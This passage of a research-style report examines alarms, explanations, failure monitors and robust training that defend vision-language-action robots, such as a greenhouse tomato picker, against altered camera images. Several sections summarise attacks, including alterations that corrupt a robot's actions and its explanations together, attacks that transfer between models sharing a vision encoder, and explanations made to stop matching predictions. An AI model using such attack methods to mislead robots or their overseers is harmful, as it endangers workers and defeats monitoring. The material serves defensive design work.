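However, a worker responds to events, not individual frames, and the 48 true alarms all belong to one event. Grouping frames into events can make the result much better or worse, depending on when the false alarms occur. The table compares a system that reports every flagged frame, merging those close together, with one that waits until at least five of the ten frames in a second are flagged.

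| When the 288 false alarms occur | Rule for reporting an event | False events | Real events | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singly, at random | Any flagged frame | About 288 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Singly, at random | Five of ten frames | Almost none | 1 | Almost 100% |
| In 12 bursts of 24 frames | Any flagged frame | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| In 12 bursts of 24 frames | Five of ten frames | 12 | 1 | 8% |

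False alarms are more likely to come in bursts than independently, because consecutive frames look alike. A worker in a plain coat who triggers the detector in one frame will probably trigger it in the next 23 as well. If false alarms were independent, the chance of five in a given second would be about one in four trillion.

Missed detections can cluster in the same way. A 95% detection rate can mean that the detector catches 95% of the frames in every attack, or that it catches every frame in 95% of attacks and none in the rest. Waiting for five frames also lets very short attacks through. One altered frame may be enough to do harm, since OpenVLA-OFT carries out eight actions from a single image in the LIBERO simulations.

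One attack per shift is also far more than most greenhouses should expect. With one attack in 250 shifts and 12 false events per shift, there would be 3,000 false events for every real one. By the time of the attack, the worker would probably have stopped reading the messages.

Naming the cause correctly can improve these odds. Suppose the shift with 12 false events and one attack also includes nine periods of real glare. A system that can only report attacks would be right in one of 22 messages. A system that correctly identifies the glare would be right in 10 of 22, or 45%, giving the worker more reason to keep reading them. This is one of the better arguments for adding explanations to an alarm, but it depends on the system being able to tell glare from an attack.

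### What each use of an alarm needs

The attack in this example lasts five seconds. An explanation of 40 tokens, or about 30 words, takes 1.4 seconds to generate at the original OpenVLA's speed. The worker needs another 7.5 seconds to read it at four words per second, and so finishes almost four seconds after the attack ends. An explanation can't prevent harm from an attack this short, so an automatic system has to respond first.

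| Use | What it needs | What the words add | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or slow the arm | A fast alarm | Nothing | Lost working time |
| Switch to another sensor | An alarm that identifies the affected camera | Nothing that a short code can't | A poorer view for a while |
| Ask the operator | A likely cause and a remedy | Most of the benefit | The operator's attention |
| Investigate later | Saved images, movements and alarm times | An easier search through the records | Storage and some of the investigator's time |

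If the arm takes two minutes to restart after a stop, it loses 24 minutes, or 5% of the shift, by stopping for the 12 false events. If it slows to half speed for ten seconds each time instead, it loses one minute in total. It would make sense to slow down at the first flagged frame and stop only if the alarm continues. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example when the arm is holding something heavy above a person.

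Switching cameras can keep the robot working, but not at full performance, as the *LIBERO-Plus* tests with a blacked-out scene camera showed. It helps only if the other camera's images are unaltered.

Explanations are most useful to the operator, who needs to know whether to clean a lens, move a lamp or disconnect a video feed. A later investigator needs the original data more, because a message generated from an altered image may repeat the error under investigation. The robot should therefore save the image along with the message. Summaries can still make long records easier to use. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) presents RONAR, a system that selects key events from a robot's run and describes them in words, and tests how often its explanations of failures are correct.

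### Explanations of robot failures

There is better evidence on explanations of ordinary robot failures than on explanations of altered images. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, tested whether an explanation helps a robot correct its own mistake. Their system works after the run has ended:

1. It turns camera images, depth measurements, sound and the robot's own state into a text record of what was where.
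2. GPT-4 uses the record to check whether the robot achieved each step of its plan.
3. If a step failed, GPT-4 receives the earlier events and explains the cause. In one example, the robot couldn't put a pot on the stove because it had dropped the pot eight seconds earlier.
4. If every step succeeded but the task still failed, GPT-4 looks for an error in the plan.
5. The explanation becomes part of the prompt for a new plan.

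On 100 simulated failures, human evaluators judged 86 of the explanations correct and informative. New plans made with the explanations completed 80 of the tasks, compared with 50 for plans made without them. (These counts are converted from the published percentages.) The improvement is large, but the explanations also included information about earlier events that the planner otherwise lacked. Comparing these results with those of a planner given only a plain list of the events would show how much the explanation itself contributed.

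More accurate explanations didn't always lead to more recoveries. Of the 43 failures in carrying out a plan, one simplified version of the system explained 33 correctly and recovered from 22. Another, which asked GPT-4 directly for an explanation without checking each step, explained 20 correctly but recovered from 26. A robot's recovery rate is therefore a poor measure of whether its explanations are correct.

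The simulated tests also gave the system the true identity and state of every object, information that may be wrong when an image has been altered. In tests on 30 real failures with ordinary object detectors, Liu and colleagues report slightly lower performance because of perception errors. Without sound, the accuracy of explanations for failures in carrying out a plan dropped by around 20% in these real tests, partly because a falling object can be easier to hear than to see.

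Newer systems use a VLM trained specifically to recognise failures. *Guardian* describes one that learned from written, step-by-step reasoning about failures, many of which were created by modifying successful runs. Adding it to a robot controller raised task success in simulation and on real robots. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) also uses VLMs to detect failures in tasks that people specify in words.

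Other recent work focuses on warning of failures during a run. *ReAP* (2026) predicts the risk of a particular action rather than recognising visible failures, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) searches recorded runs for early signs of failure. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) proposes a lightweight monitor for VLAs, while *RoboMonitor* (2026) aims to reduce the number of labelled examples a monitor needs.

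A failure monitor can react to a missed grasp whether fog, an attack or a loose screw caused it, so it might catch attacks that don't show up in image statistics. But it can't report the image as the cause unless it also checks the image, and if it recognises only visible failures, it may respond too late to prevent harm.

### What people do with an explanation

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested whether explanations help people without specialist training fix a robot. In simulated runs, the robot tried to move an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter and failed for one of six reasons, such as the object being hidden or out of reach. Each of the 70 participants diagnosed six failures without an explanation, then 12 more with either one of four kinds of explanation or none.

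Explanations that gave a reason, such as "because the object is hidden from view", helped people identify the cause and choose a remedy. Stating only that the robot couldn't find the object was significantly less helpful for identifying the cause. Mentioning the robot's last completed step also helped. The benefit extended to internal faults, which people couldn't see in the pictures, so explanations may also help with image alterations that people can't see.

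However, every explanation in this experiment was true, because the researchers wrote each one to match the actual cause. Participants also received a score after each failure, so they may have learned which sentence went with which remedy.

In a second experiment with 41 people, a program generated some of the explanations. Ten versions of the program produced the right sentence 82% of the time on average, and the researchers used the best one. Its explanations clearly helped people identify causes, but the improvement in choosing remedies fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Das and colleagues conclude that these explanations were as effective as the scripted ones, but groups of 12 to 15 people are too small to establish that. They also don't report how people responded when the program was wrong.

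*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study to the case of altered images. It gave question-answering models greyscale pictures while the participants, who didn't know this, saw the same pictures in colour. A greenhouse worker who looks at the tomatoes while the robot receives an altered image would be in a similar position. The study used only questions that the models answered correctly when given the colour picture and wrongly when given the greyscale one. Half of the 160 participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the models' explanations.

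The explanations made the models seem more capable. Averaged over the models and data sets, ratings of their ability to recognise colours rose from 1.7 to 2.2 on a five-point scale, although the models had received no colour information. Ratings of overall competence rose from 1.7 to 2.0. One explanation mentioned green trees, which the model must have guessed from the context. People rated colour recognition slightly below the other abilities with or without explanations.

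The ratings stayed low in both groups, so the explanations didn't persuade people that the wrong answers were right. The models also weren't trained to report a missing colour, and a message such as "This image has no colour" might have worked much better. No published user study seems to have tested how people act on a robot's explanation of an altered image. Das and colleagues studied true explanations of ordinary faults, and Sieker and colleagues studied explanations that didn't mention that the images had been altered.

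Research on other tasks suggests that wrong explanations can do harm. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people used explanations from ChatGPT to check factual claims. When the explanations were wrong, people relied on them too much and did worse than with no evidence. Contrastive explanations, which argue both for and against a claim, reduced the problem. A greenhouse display could similarly list two possible causes and a way to choose between them: "If a second camera also shows the tint, check the lamps. If it doesn't, check this camera and its video connection."

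*Believing without Seeing* (2025) reports that showing people scores for the quality of a VLM's explanations can also reduce overreliance. One score measures how well an explanation matches the image. On a robot, this score would have the same weakness as the explanation if a program calculated it from the same altered image.

People who can't see an image already have ways to check an AI system's description of it. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) scans the barcode on a can before asking an AI system to describe it, and trusts the description if the two agree. Another takes three or four pictures from different angles, which helps if one photograph is bad but not if a fault affects them all. An operator facing an imperceptible alteration is in much the same position as these users, and also needs a source that doesn't depend on the image.

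### When the explanation fails together with the robot

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a common VLA design in which the image reaches the language model through a visual encoder. Evidence-3's movements and explanations therefore depend on the same embeddings. If an alteration makes an unripe tomato's embedding resemble a ripe one's, the same error may lead the arm to pick the tomato and produce a matching message that mentions no problem.

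Testing the two outputs separately can hide this problem. Suppose that, over 1,000 altered images, the arm makes a mistake on 100 and the explainer fails to give a warning on 100. The arm would make about 10 mistakes without warning if the errors were independent, but 100 if both failed on the same images. Kim's group reports how accurate Evidence-3's movements and words are, but not how often both are wrong on the same image.

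Using a different model for the explanations may not be a sufficient safeguard. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) points out that an attacker can prepare an alteration on an open model and use it against any system with the same vision encoder. Products from different companies can therefore share a weakness.

A user also can't assume that an attack will affect both a robot's explanation and its movement. Baia, Poggioni and Cavallaro (2023), in *Black-box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and its Natural Language Explanations*, found that an attacker can make a model's textual explanations stop matching its predictions. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) examines the same problem in vision-language-action models (VLAs).

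Explanations also give an attacker a way to influence the user. An attacker can suppress a plain alarm or trigger it falsely, but with a false explanation can also send a worker to the wrong place. To limit the damage, a designer could prevent explanations from making the robot less cautious on their own. For example, the message "This will not affect the task" should not restart a stopped arm unless another source confirms it.

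A second model can be a partly independent check even if it uses the same image. An early example is *Classifier Labels as Language Grounding for Explanations* (2018), in which a mobile robot had to recognise which floor it was on. A program found the image features that mattered most to the robot's classifier, and a separate detector supplied the words for them. A second model with its own encoder would probably help most against small optimised changes, which often work less well on models they weren't designed for, as Huang's experiments showed. It would help much less against a strong hue shift, because it would receive the same wrong colours.

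A second camera can reveal an edited feed, but it still depends on the light. Joint sensors and microphones don't depend on light, but they can't tell whether a tomato is ripe. The best extra sensor therefore depends on which alterations are most likely.

Independence also matters for false alarms. Two detectors might each catch 95% of attacked frames and wrongly flag 0.1% of the others, or 288 frames per shift. If their errors are independent, a system that requires both to agree catches about 90% of attacked frames and produces about 0.3 false alarms per shift. A system that accepts an alarm from either one catches 99.75% but produces about 576 false alarms. Detectors that use the same image would produce many more false alarms under the stricter rule than independent ones, because the worker in the plain coat could trigger both.

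### Robust training without explanations

A developer can also train the robot to act correctly despite an alteration, so that no one has to read an explanation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, trained π0 to produce the same movements whether or not its inputs were altered. During training, a selection program favoured the types of alteration that increased the model's error most, while still trying the others. They also added small, deliberately harmful errors to the example movements so that the model would learn to tolerate inaccurate actions.

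Across 17 kinds of disturbance in LIBERO, including changes to images, instructions and movements, average success rose from 62.6% to 76.6%. For the six that altered the camera image directly, the average rose from 62.6% to 90.0%. Performance without disturbance (96.0% before and 95.5% after) and the time per run hardly changed.

Training on randomly chosen alterations did not work as well. It raised success under image noise from 51.4% to 64.1% but lowered it under colour changes from 61.7% to 54.0%, and average success over all 17 disturbances fell slightly. Evidence-3 also learned from random alterations, so it may have the same weakness.

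*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits training into two stages. The model first learns from gradually stronger alterations to instructions and images, then trains on unaltered data again to recover its precision. The table gives the paper's success rates for π0 in LIBERO, in percent, with the same types and strengths of alteration for each method.

| Alteration | No robust training | RobustVLA | STRONG-VLA |
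|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 61.7 | 69.5 | 93.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 51.4 | 93.8 | 81.3 |
| Rotated image | 73.3 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| Shifted image | 74.6 | 92.7 | 93.0 |

STRONG-VLA is much better for colour changes, which matter most to a tomato picker, while RobustVLA is better for noise. With OpenVLA, success under noise was 0.8% without robust training, 1.0% with STRONG-VLA and 60.9% with RobustVLA.

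The strength of the alteration matters as much as its type. In another of STRONG-VLA's tests, π0 succeeded almost 92% of the time under Gaussian noise without robust training, compared with 51.4% in the table, presumably because the noise was much weaker.

Robust training also doesn't transfer reliably to new visual alterations. On four kinds of changing image noise excluded from STRONG-VLA's training, average success changed by +0.1 percentage points for OpenVLA, −0.6 for OpenVLA-OFT and +0.6 for π0. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 already succeeded more than 90% of the time, so they had little room to improve, but OpenVLA succeeded 68.6% of the time and hardly improved either. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to unfamiliar visual changes remains limited.

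Both groups also tested their methods on real robot arms. On one task under various disturbances, RobustVLA succeeded 92.5% of the time with 25 demonstrations, compared with 37.5% for π0. With 100 demonstrations, the figures were 95.0% and 65.0%, so more data narrowed the gap. STRONG-VLA raised OpenVLA-OFT's success under colour changes from 6 to 12 out of 20 attempts over two tasks. Success with unaltered images fell from 18 to 16, though that drop could easily be chance.

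These results are stronger evidence of protection than anything published for Evidence-3 because they measure task completion, but they mostly concern random alterations. RobustVLA's training included small optimised image changes, but neither group's main tests included an image attack optimised against the finished model. Nobody has compared robust training and explanations on the same tasks.

Robust training suits frequent, mild changes such as passing clouds, but it can make a growing problem harder to notice. If dirt builds up on the lens, a robust robot may keep working normally until the dirt exceeds what its training covered, and then fail without warning. A short maintenance message, such as "The camera image is getting less sharp; check the lens", could prevent this. The message doesn't need to arrive within seconds, and the worker can verify it by looking at the lens.
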